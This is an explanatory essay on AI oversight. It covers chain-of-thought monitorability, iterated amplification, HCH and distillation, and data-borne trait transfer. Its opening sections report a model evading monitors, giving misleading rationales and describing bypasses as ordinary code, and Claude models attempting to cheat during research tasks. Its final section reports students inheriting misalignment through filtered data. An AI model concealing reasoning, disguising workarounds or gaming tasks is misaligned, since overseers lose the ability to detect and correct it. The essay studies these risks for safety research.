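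They call the opportunity fragile. Models first learn to use words as people do by training on huge amounts of human writing. Reinforcement learning on results doesn't reward them for keeping to that usage, and in earlier experiments it made language models drift away from readable English. Optimising the written reasoning itself, as process supervision does, can make it less informative about how the model reached its decision. A new architecture could also let a model reason internally for longer before it has to write anything.

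### Astra and the decline in 2026

For a while the measurements were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't appear to make models' reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that wrote more could match a larger one that wrote less and was easier to monitor, but it needed extra computing, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' poor control over their own reasoning text as reassuring.

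GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has weakened both findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed tasks and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor, answering questions about what Astra had done. Depending on the task, the monitor had to tell whether a planted hint had changed the answer, which method Astra had used, or whether Astra had cheated. The score counts both the real cases the monitor catches and the innocent ones it clears, so flagging everything doesn't help.

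A monitor that saw only the written reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed with longer reasoning but persisted in two sets of tasks, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion" and "Destructive Actions". In these tasks, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, as in the example of the manager and brand C. Oddly, Astra's final answers in the patient-opinion tasks cited the planted information more often than Sol's did. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra overall.

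Astra's wording also shows small signs of trouble. When it got around a constraint in a coding task, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more openly called such workarounds bypasses. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, found that people could generally follow its reasoning, but that the style was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases of unclear meaning, some of which would probably make sense to a reader with the right context.

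The institute's most worrying measurement came from giving models competition mathematics problems and allowing them no written reasoning. It estimated how long a problem could take a human before the model's success rate fell to half. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result, and the institute had little time for testing. Even a much smaller increase would mean that Astra can do more tasks than Sol without writing out its reasoning.

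OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning far better than earlier models and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of Astra concealing reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that holds up, work too hard for the model to do without writing should still leave traces in its text, though Mowshowitz's point about the notebook still applies.

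People disagree about the cause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives several reasons in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Models have become much smarter without written reasoning and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.

That last reason bears on OpenAI's main safeguard. Pachocki says the company has tried to reward results without supervising the chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning in part of the training of recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with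 its analysis.

Astra also uses recurrent depth, a technique in which the network processes the same text several times so that it can do more computation before it writes. Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Mowshowitz accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth but doubts that greater capability explains the rest of the decline. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected a silent mathematics figure of five to nine minutes. He adds that if OpenAI is right and capability alone is the cause, the outlook is worse, because reversing a design choice would not fix the problem. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further,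 until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

Reading a model's written reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic had Claude models do alignment research on their own and used Claude Opus 4.8 to read about 1,600 of the transcripts. It found attempts to cheat in 39, a count that can't include cheating that left no trace in a transcript. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show up in its reasoning, but warns that future models' misbehaviour may not.

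### What stays hidden inside each step

Separate contexts mainly help developers see what passes between steps. If a call receives only a subquestion and a few earlier answers, a developer knows exactly what information reached it. Other steps can influence it only through text that people can read, keep and alter. This also makes it harder for steps to share a private code, especially if the developer paraphrases the messages, as Carlsmith suggests.

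Inside a step, the model is as opaque as before. Suppose a call has to judge whether brand C delivers on time. Separation keeps the manager's preference for C out of that call, but it doesn't remove a preference for famous brands that the model acquired in training. Every call to the same model would share that preference, so comparing several calls wouldn't expose it. The call that chooses the subquestions receives the whole problem, and can favour C by leaving out any subquestion about its late deliveries. A subquestion can also reveal its purpose, for instance if C is the only brand it mentions.

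A short step can also contain a lot of reasoning. If the institute's estimate is roughly right, a model can do mathematics in one step, with no visible working, that would take a person half an hour. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore recommends that developers measure what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning, and establish that it can't cause a catastrophe that way. For an agent built from many steps, these measurements would also indicate how capable the model inside each step can safely be. OpenAI's finding about smaller models suggests using weaker models and having them write more, if the developer can afford the extra computing. Iterated amplification starts this way, but distillation then trains each new model to do in one call what used to take many visible calls.

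## Amplification: many copies on one question

Amplification is the half of the cycle in which people can still follow the work. A person, H, receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q1. A copy of the current model X answers it with A1. H reads the answer, writes Q2, and carries on until there are k subanswers, then uses them to write the final answer A. Christiano and colleagues record the exchange as a transcript:

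```
τ = (Q, Q1, A1, Q2, A2, ..., Qk, Ak, A)
```

Each subquestion goes to an independent copy of X, which receives neither Q nor the other subquestions. H sees each subanswer before writing the next subquestion, so later subquestions can build on earlier answers. In one of the 2018 puzzles, a fixed rule, σ, sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, and Q is where 5 ends up after four applications of σ. H asks where 5 ends up after two applications and gets the answer 19. H then asks where 19 ends up after two applications and gets 42, so H answers 42. H only has to know that four applications are the same as two followed by two more.

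H doesn't need to read all the material either. If Q is about a hundred-page design document, H can read small parts of it and send out subquestions about the rest.

### Comparing two transit systems

Christiano and colleagues also sketch a realistic case, in which a city compares two designs for public transport. H asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what might go wrong with each. Suppose the designs are a tram line and a network of bus lanes. The transcript might read:

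| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Q | Which design is better? |
| Q1 | Which is more useful? |
| A1 | The tram is faster and more reliable, but it misses two outer districts. |
| Q2 | Which costs less in total? |
| A2 | The bus lanes, by £208 million over thirty years. |
| Q3 | What could go wrong with each? |
| A3 | The tram tunnel could flood. Delivery vans could block the bus lanes. |
| A | The bus lanes are better. |

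H still has to make value judgments that the subanswers don't settle: how much money a faster journey is worth, whether a system may leave out two districts, and how much risk of flooding is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgments in training along with the skill of analysis.

In this step of amplification, X answers Q2 in a single call. At another point in training, Q2 comes up on its own, and H splits it into subquestions too. The paper suggests asking about construction costs, maintenance costs, non-financial costs such as disruption, and how to weigh present costs against future ones. Suppose the tram costs £900 million to build and £10 million a year to maintain, and the bus lanes cost £300 million to build and £30 million a year to maintain. Over thirty years, both come to £1.2 billion. But if H discounts future costs by 3% a year, the tram comes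 to £1,096 million and the bus lanes to £888 million, which gives the £208 million difference mentioned earlier.

The right discount rate depends partly on facts, such as the interest the city pays on its debt, and partly on how much the city cares about people who will pay later, which is another value judgment. By the time A2 reaches H at the first level, it looks like a plain fact.

The other branches also involve hidden judgments. To compare usefulness, H asks which groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, how many people will travel, and how long they will wait. If H never lists night-shift workers as a group, nobody further down the tree will bring them up.

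### HCH

If X can do nothing at first, the first round of amplification produces whatever H can do alone. The second round produces what H can do with helpers who each work like H alone, and the third gives those helpers helpers of their own. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The abbreviation contains itself because the definition does:

```
HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, when H can put any subquestion to HCH
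```

One can picture amplification as a tree of copies of the same person, whom *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* calls Rosa. Rosa faces a task too big for her memory and lifespan, so she hands parts of it to copies of herself, who hand smaller parts to further copies. The process ends when the task is done or when more copies would no longer change the answer.

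Nobody could run such a tree at full size. If each Rosa asks ten subquestions, a tree seven levels deep contains more than a million copies of her. HCH is still useful as a standard, because iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. Training moves the model towards the answer the tree would give, so the final model should approximate that answer.

Comparing the trained model with HCH also separates two kinds of failure. If the model can't write a good transit plan but HCH could, the fault lies in the training. If HCH couldn't either, better training on its answers wouldn't help, and the method needs a different way of organising the people. *Capability amplification* argues that, for any collaboration of people, a design that works for the tree is easier to find than a full amplification procedure, so researchers should look for tasks the tree can't do.

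A million copies of Rosa share her blind spots, so HCH isn't a standard of truth. It may not be a very high standard of capability either. When Christiano defined HCH in 2016, he guessed that a version built from a program that only predicts people would probably be less capable than the program itself.

### Meta-execution

In HCH, the person at the top reads the whole question. Meta-execution is Christiano's variant in which no single worker sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning. It relies on pointers, which are labels that each stand for a piece of data. A worker can pass on a pointer without looking at the data.

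Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains the need for pointers with the task of sorting a list of a million items. The list is too long to send to the first worker, so a scheme that passes everything in plain text fails immediately. With pointers, she can instead receive the message "Sort [list]", where [list] is a pointer to the list. She asks a colleague to cut [list] in half and gets back two new pointers. She asks two others to sort the halves and a fourth to merge them, then returns a pointer to the result. The halves may still be very long, so her colleagues split them in the same way. Eventually a worker compares just two items, without anyone having read the whole list.

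A worker in meta-execution can open a pointer, create another worker, send a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Each pointer she opens and each message she sends uses up part of a budget, which she shares with the workers she consults. The original input also reaches the first worker as a pointer, inside a question such as "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" Christiano wanted to limit what workers see partly because this should make them harder to attack.

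Some abilities are lost when a task is split among many copies. In an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal, someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If no translator is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may retain no French and only suggest using a dictionary.

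Christiano proposes splitting tasks even though this limits what the overseer can do. In *Universality and security amplification*, he calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thinks this loss may be acceptable if the system can learn to use outside sources, such as dictionaries and human experts. He doesn't know whether a large enough group of these overseers could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck.

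### How much the copies have to add

The proposal makes two claims about what delegation can do, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weaker claim is that H can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption. The improvement can be small, since the next model has something to learn even if ten copies do only "10% better" than one. The copies can work one after another, so the task needn't divide into parts that can be done at the same time. They also don't pursue competing goals, at least if training has worked. If H has no better method, a final copy of X can read the subanswers and respond to Q, and it should usually do better than a copy that hasn't read them.

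Subanswers can also mislead, so splitting a question into subquestions doesn't guarantee a better answer. But in the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a model that answered subquestions in separate contexts was about two points more accurate than the same model with no written reasoning. Even a gain that small would be useful for amplification if distillation then lost less accuracy than was gained.

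The weak claim has to hold in every round, and even that wouldn't be enough. If a model starts at 100 on some scale of ability and gains 10 points in the first round, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and so on, it improves every round but never gets past 120.

The stronger claim is that there is no such ceiling. Under this claim, a person above some threshold of ability can reach any level by delegating, given enough copies and time, and at least some people are above that threshold. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes this as an intuition that people such as Rosa could solve any relevant task if they had long enough.

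*Capability amplification* defines more precisely what would make the claim false. A system C is reachable from a system A if the amplified version of A is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some intermediate system that is itself reachable from A. An obstruction is a division of all possible systems into a low group and a high group such that amplifying a member of the low group never produces anything as good as a member of the high group. The strong claim is that no important obstruction lies between an unaided person and the systems people want to build.

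Christiano gives an artificial example of an obstruction. Suppose his brain contains a random yes or no for every possible string of ones and zeros, and the only way to find out which is to read him the string at one digit per second. If each amplification step lasts an hour, no number of copies can get his response to a string of 4,000 digits, because an hour has only 3,600 seconds. Splitting the string doesn't help, since the response to the whole is unrelated to the responses to the parts. This matters in practice only if people have important knowledge of that kind. Some of a translator's feel for a language may be like this.

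An argument from computing supports the strong claim, but it doesn't require the workers to understand what they're doing. A computer needs only a few basic operations to run any program, and a faster computer does the same things sooner. People can carry out these operations with pencil and paper, so a big enough crowd of them can compute anything a computer can. By this argument, a crowd of clerks would count as an advanced AI if they executed the AI's program line by line without any idea what it did. Iterated amplification needs workers who understand enough to choose the questions and judge the answers, and it's much less clear that such workers can reach any level of capability.

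### Workers who know only algebra

Christiano himself raised a case that he said "sounds like a hard problem." Suppose H works for one day, has never encountered calculus, and has to produce a very good textbook on general relativity. No copy can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread over many copies, yet together they have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

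Eliezer Yudkowsky used a similar case as an objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). His workers are smart but start out knowing only arithmetic. Each works for only one day and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

Ordinary training follows slopes: it works out how the error would change if each number in the network moved a little. Some faster methods also use curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. A network with a million numbers has a million slopes, but the full table of its curvatures, the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes out the table. It picks a direction v, takes a tiny step of size ε from the current numbers w, and compares the slopes before and after:

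```
curvature along v  ≈  [ slopes(w + ε·v) − slopes(w) ] / ε
```

A worker who knows algebra could do this subtraction and division if she were given the formula. She couldn't say why the result is useful, and it's hard to see how she would come up with the idea. Yudkowsky chose the example because curvature has everyday analogies, such as acceleration, but he knew of none that would let a person without calculus use this method in a design. He added that someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with such an analogy.

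He then argues that either some worker comes to understand the method, which the time limit rules out, or the system understands it while no worker does. In the second case, the workers are running a program they can't follow, like "an immortal dog" trained to operate a computer. That would be a way to get capability, but it's hard to see how the workers' good intentions could guide what the program does.

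Giving the workers more time would weaken the objection. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do "nice things". But the proposal needs a great many examples of people working, and he understood from Christiano that these would be too expensive if each person had to work for a month. He also thought the realistic version would start with helpers less able than Christiano, and doubted that workers with an IQ of 90 who each had only a day would ever invent the wheel.

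Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as legitimate but disagreed with the conclusion. He said that even people who only have a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. He thought the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and suggested that the two of them settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying them. He didn't propose testing Hessian-free optimisation itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he expected that people could do things that looked even harder to him.

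### Experiments with people

Ought tried some of this with human workers. One goal was for a group to solve a hard exercise from a textbook none of them had read, with each person working for perhaps fifteen minutes and no one learning the whole subject.

In 2020, Ought tested an easier task, checking arguments. It prepared short arguments, some valid and some not, for claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

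In a relay on mathematics problems, each volunteer worked for about ten minutes and left notes for the next. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending his whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when there was a clear next step in the notes. In one problem about prime numbers, the team needed a fast primality test, which he could write without understanding the rest of the problem. The groups found the problems hard, but the organisers couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

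These results don't count strongly against the threshold claim. The groups were small and untrained, whereas HCH has no size limit. The relay also passed the work along a chain, so the notes got longer with every turn, while a worker in a tree reads only a subquestion and its answers. But these explanations also make the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed group was too small or badly organised.

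### Models that call copies of themselves

Language models make larger trees practical. In 2021, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. People could judge a step without having read the book. In about 5% of cases, the result matched the quality of a summary written by a person. More often, the summaries left out important details or missed the broader context, as one would expect if an important theme looks minor in each passage.

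The splits in that system were fixed in advance, but more recent systems let the model choose them. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally describes how this works. A model pauses, writes a subquestion, and waits while a fresh call that sees only the subquestion works out the answer. The first call receives only the answer, without the reasoning behind it. This is amplification with a model in H's place, so it can test what delegation adds but not whether a person can manage the delegation.

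In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a practical version for very long inputs. The main model receives only a few facts about the text, such as its length and opening, and can write programs that search the text, cut it up and send the pieces to other model calls. This is close to meta-execution, because the main model works with a pointer to something it never reads in full.

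In one of the tests, OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and then answer a question about the totals. In a harder variant, it must find all the pairs of entries that meet a condition, and the score reflects both how many of the correct pairs it finds and how many of the pairs it reports are correct. In the table below, "levels" means how deep the calls can go. With three levels, for example, a helper can call helpers that can call helpers.

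| | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text itself | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Programs only, no helpers | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of helpers | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Delegation clearly helped GPT-5, even though its helpers were the smaller GPT-5-mini rather than true copies. On the pairs task, much of the gain came from writing programs. But on the entries task, writing programs without helpers did worse than reading the text, because the model had to classify entries by keywords. The first test had 50 questions and the second only 20, so small differences mean little.

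Using more than one level of helpers hurt Qwen3-Coder's performance on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent programming errors, since each extra level gives it another chance to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays. More levels are therefore not always better, even when one level helps, and later rounds of amplification need answers good enough to build on.

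A second experiment measured how much it matters who does the splitting. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. The model solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% with helpers, and 65.6% with helpers and hints from the researchers about how to split the problems. In mathematics, delegating without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while delegating with hints raised it to 32.0%. In chess, delegating raised the score from 36.6% to 93.0% even without hints.

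Models can learn to split problems better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model delegating, and its scores on four unrelated tasks improved by a median of 28%. But the hints and the examples came from people or models that could already split such problems, whereas the algebra workers have nobody to give them hints about calculus.

### Where the disagreement stands

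Christiano was right that the question is empirical, and the experiments so far mostly support his weak claim. A capable model often does better with helpers than alone, sometimes by a lot, and usually without further training. The failures, such as mathematics without hints, show that splitting a question badly can be worse than not splitting it. H is supposed to prevent bad splits, but the experiments with models did not include H.

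These experiments provide very little evidence for the strong claim. In the OOLONG tests, the full text was too long to handle well in one pass, but each entry was easy to classify. The reasoning problems were already built from subproblems. In Yudkowsky's example, by contrast, no single step is long, and the difficulty is forming an idea that none of the workers has the background to understand. An experiment can show large gains from delegation on a million lines of text without testing whether delegation can overcome that difficulty.

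Amplification can now start from a language model that has read many calculus textbooks and can explain Hessian-free optimisation in its first answer. This removes the practical problem of getting from algebra to this method, but it doesn't support decomposition, because the model got the knowledge from people who had studied for years. The same difficulty would return with an idea as far beyond today's models as calculus is beyond someone who learned algebra this morning. H, the person in the loop, may meet it sooner, because H has to combine subanswers from models that know more mathematics than H does.

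## Distillation: training a fast copy

A full tree of workers grows exponentially with its depth and soon becomes too large to run. Distillation avoids running the full tree by training a model to give, in a single call, the answer that H and the helpers reached together. In the next round, H asks the new model subquestions, and its answers already reflect the work of the levels below. Each round of amplification therefore takes about the same resources as the one before, however large a tree the model replaces.

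### Copying answers or scoring them

The model can learn from the amplified system by imitation or through a reward. In imitation, H and the helpers write the answer themselves, such as a comparison of the tram and the bus lanes for the city's transport question, and the model learns to predict it. With a reward, the model writes the comparison. H asks the helpers whether the cost figures are right and whether the comparison leaves out any passengers, then scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent.

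Imitation gives the model less opportunity to cheat than training on a reward does. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that in ordinary supervised learning the label doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the model can't improve its score by influencing the label. The same holds when a model imitates an amplified system, because H's team never reads the model's answer. When the model is trained on a reward, the team reads the answer before judging it, so a misleading answer can earn a high mark. Yudkowsky expects that a model much smarter than its judges, trained to get high approval from them, would learn to manipulate them. The proposal is meant to avoid this by making the judges smarter than the model, since they consist of H and many copies of the model.

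The simplest form of imitation is a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano argues that this idea is more sensible than it looks but seriously flawed. One objection is that a person is never in the AI's situation, but this is easy to answer by imagining that the person operates the AI by remote control, so that both produce outputs in the same format. A harder problem is that an amplified system may do things that the model can't copy. If H's team writes a ten-page proof that the model can't follow, imitation teaches the model to write something that looks like a proof. A model trained instead on the team's ratings of its answers could learn to give a simpler argument that it can get right, or to admit that it doesn't know.

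Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* recommends approval for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation for very powerful ones, which can copy people successfully. Real systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others, so neither method fully suits them. A compromise is to train the model on the reward but penalise it for moving too far from an imitation. Christiano and colleagues used plain imitation in their 2018 experiments, although they suspected many important applications would need a reward.

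### The 2018 algorithm

Training a network takes far more examples than one person can supply. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a second network, H', that learns to do H's part of the work. Their algorithm runs four processes at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of the current model X, and the program saves each transcript.
2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict what H does next, whether that is asking a particular subquestion or giving a final answer.
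3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program saves only each question and its final answer.
4. X learns to predict those final answers.

H' should need much less data than X, because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because X returns nonsense at first, and H's reaction to nonsense is a poor guide to what H will do with good answers. For the helpers in the third process, the researchers used a running average of recent versions of X, which seemed to make training more stable.

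X learns H's judgment only through H', which is itself an imitation of H. The program also has to train X on every kind of subquestion that may come up, or X will give H' useless help. In the experiments, the researchers could choose a suitable mix of questions in advance, but they wrote that for a realistic task the designer would have to work it out.

### Applying a rule 63 times

The permutation puzzle, which asks where a number ends up after repeated applications of the rule σ, shows how X can learn hard questions when H knows only how to do easy ones. H can look up the result of a single application and always gets the correct one. For anything more, H halves the number of applications:

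```
σ^(2k)(x)   = σ^k( σ^k(x) )
σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ( σ^k( σ^k(x) ) )
```

To apply σ 45 times, for example, H asks X where the number ends up after 22 applications, asks where that result ends up after 22 more, and looks up the last step. The exponents fall into five levels:

| Applications of σ | What H needs |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Direct lookups only |
| 4–7 | X's answers for 2–3 |
| 8–15 | X's answers for 4–7 |
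| 16–31 | X's answers for 8–15 |
| 32–63 | X's answers for 16–31 |

When training starts, X is useless and the amplified system is reliable only on the top row. X learns to predict the amplified system's answers on that row. The amplified system then starts getting the next row right, and X learns that row too. This continues down the table. The program splits each question only once and never builds the whole tree.

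Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy at each level and found that X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once.

A complete tree for 63 applications would need 63 lookups, as many as applying the rule one step at a time, so splitting the question saves no work by itself. X saves work by learning to answer in one call.

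### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on this puzzle and four others:

| Puzzle | Typical question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after k applications of σ? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
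| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The puzzle size started at 8 and could rise to 64, increasing whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers. For comparison, the researchers trained networks on the correct answers, with the same gradual increase in size. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, although nobody gave X the correct answers to learn from.

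Iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. This saved the expert's time but not computation, because X still trained on a very large number of answers, which H' and X produced. Each answer took three to ten calls to the two networks, which roughly doubled the total computation per question.

Halving an exponent always gives the right answer if the parts are right, but the shortest-path puzzle has no split with that guarantee. H asks X for the first point on the route, gets a second candidate from X or by picking a random neighbour, then asks X which candidate is closer to the destination and keeps that one. Early on, X can't estimate distances, so the choice is little better than a guess. But H can check directly whether two points are neighbours, so X learns the shortest distances first and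 can use them to estimate longer ones. X's route choices and distance estimates improve together, which is encouraging for tasks where H can only improve an answer slightly.

Christiano and colleagues accepted that, because a hand-coded algorithm stood in for H, their results don't show whether people can break down real tasks or whether a network could learn the messy way people would do it. They also chose puzzles with computable answers so that they could measure success, but the method is meant for tasks without such answers. Their program correctly answered the smallest subquestions, such as what σ does to a single number, whereas in a real task, such as comparing a city's transport plans, those subquestions go to people and models that may be wrong.

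### The steps disappear

X learns from pairs of questions and final answers, without the subquestions in between. Christiano and colleagues say that X's own procedure generally won't mirror the decomposition into subquestions. They consider this a strength because X can learn shortcuts that handle a problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving its pieces separately.

The permutation puzzle has such a shortcut. If applying σ nine times brings 5 back to itself, applying it 63 times does too, because 63 is seven times nine. A network that had learned to find these cycles could answer correctly without halving an exponent, and we couldn't tell from its answers alone which method it used.

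The shortcut is harmless here because it always works. In the transport example, however, X might learn to pick whichever design has no tunnel, because H's team usually rejects designs with tunnels. X would then match the team on most training questions, but it would still reject a tunnel if a city asked about a route where one was cheap and safe. If the team made this mistake, someone could find it by checking the cost comparison in the team's transcript, but X returns only "The bus lanes are better."

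The central tension in the proposal is that explicit steps were favored because people can read them, but each round of distillation turns those steps into another black box. By the third or fourth round, H's transcript contains a single split, and X does everything below it where H can't see. H can ask X what discount rate it used in a cost estimate, but the reply is another output of the same network and may be a justification that X made up afterwards.

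A developer could partly remedy this by continuing to use the slow amplified system for important decisions, or by having H's team answer a random sample of X's questions in explicit steps and comparing the results. The comparison would show when X's answer differs from the team's, but not when X reaches the same answer for a bad reason. The team's helpers are also copies of X or of a close predecessor, so they may share its mistakes.

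Explicit steps can make the training answers more trustworthy, but they don't make the trained model readable. Any safety they provide has to carry over when the model learns to copy those answers.

### How exact must the copy be?

An exact copy of a well-meaning person's behaviour would have that person's properties and no others. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky called this the central interesting idea in the scheme, because training for results offers nothing like it. He imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves cubes, but much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would not write a program that secretly did this.

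But no real copy is exact, so Yudkowsky asked how fast the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse. He thought it depended on the kind of error. If the copy behaved like Christiano but five IQ points duller, and everyone knew this was the only difference, he would still trust it not to hide transmitters. If the copy's outputs were merely close to the person's by some numerical measure, he expected the guarantee to vanish "pretty damn fast", since a clever adversary could put the harm into the small difference. And if people simply couldn't tell the copy from the original, they would have no protection against anything they couldn't detect.

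Ordinary imitation training seems closest to the numerical case. It lowers the average error in predicting the person's words, but we can't tell from a low average whether the remaining errors are clumsy or dangerous.

Yudkowsky also argued that very good imitation is harder than superior performance. Imitating the Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people almost perfectly would therefore already be very powerful, and developers would need some other way to make it safe before they could use it in the scheme. Imitation gets even harder in later rounds, because the model has to imitate a team made of imperfect imitations.

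According to Yudkowsky, Christiano had earlier described a way to catch unfaithful imitators. A developer would train a million varied predictors of what a person will do, look for cases where they disagree, and check those cases against a real person. Yudkowsky tried to work out how many checks this would take. Suppose a large group exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt a billion of them. It has to move only one millionth of its probability from messages a person might send to harmful ones. Each check against a real message then counts against it very slightly:

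```
after 1 million checks:    (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000  ≈  0.37
after 7 million checks:    (1 − 0.000001)^7,000,000  ≈  0.001
```

Seven million checks reduce the predictor's odds relative to an honest one to about one in a thousand. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because some of a million dishonest predictors would get lucky. If each check takes a person one day, 14 million checks would take about 38,000 years of work. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough. But he had become pessimistic about using a large set of predictors at all, partly because a million might be too few.

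Christiano's main reply was that the scheme doesn't depend on perfect imitation, which he also considered implausible. He accepts that the copies may be much duller than the original and will "mess up all over the place", as long as they don't pursue harmful aims. He doesn't think distillation alone ensures this, so he also relies on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer has access to what the model knew when it acted, and on methods for finding unusual inputs that would make the model fail. He added that if somebody convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

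### Traits hidden in the data

Recent experiments give some evidence about what a model picks up when it trains on another model's outputs. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it write text unrelated to that trait, removed anything that hinted at the trait, and trained a "student" model on the rest. In the main experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

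To test a more worrying trait, the researchers used as the teacher a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Its number lists excluded 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, the same teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that had correct answers and that a second model judged free of any sign of misalignment. This filtering removed 56% of the solutions.

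| Teacher | Training text | Result in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Told to love owls | Lists of numbers | Chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% |
| Trained on insecure code | Lists of numbers | About 10% of answers misaligned, under 1% for controls |
| Trained on insecure code | Correct mathematics solutions | About 8% of answers misaligned, under 1% for controls |

Some of the misaligned answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, although nothing in the mathematics solutions resembled that.

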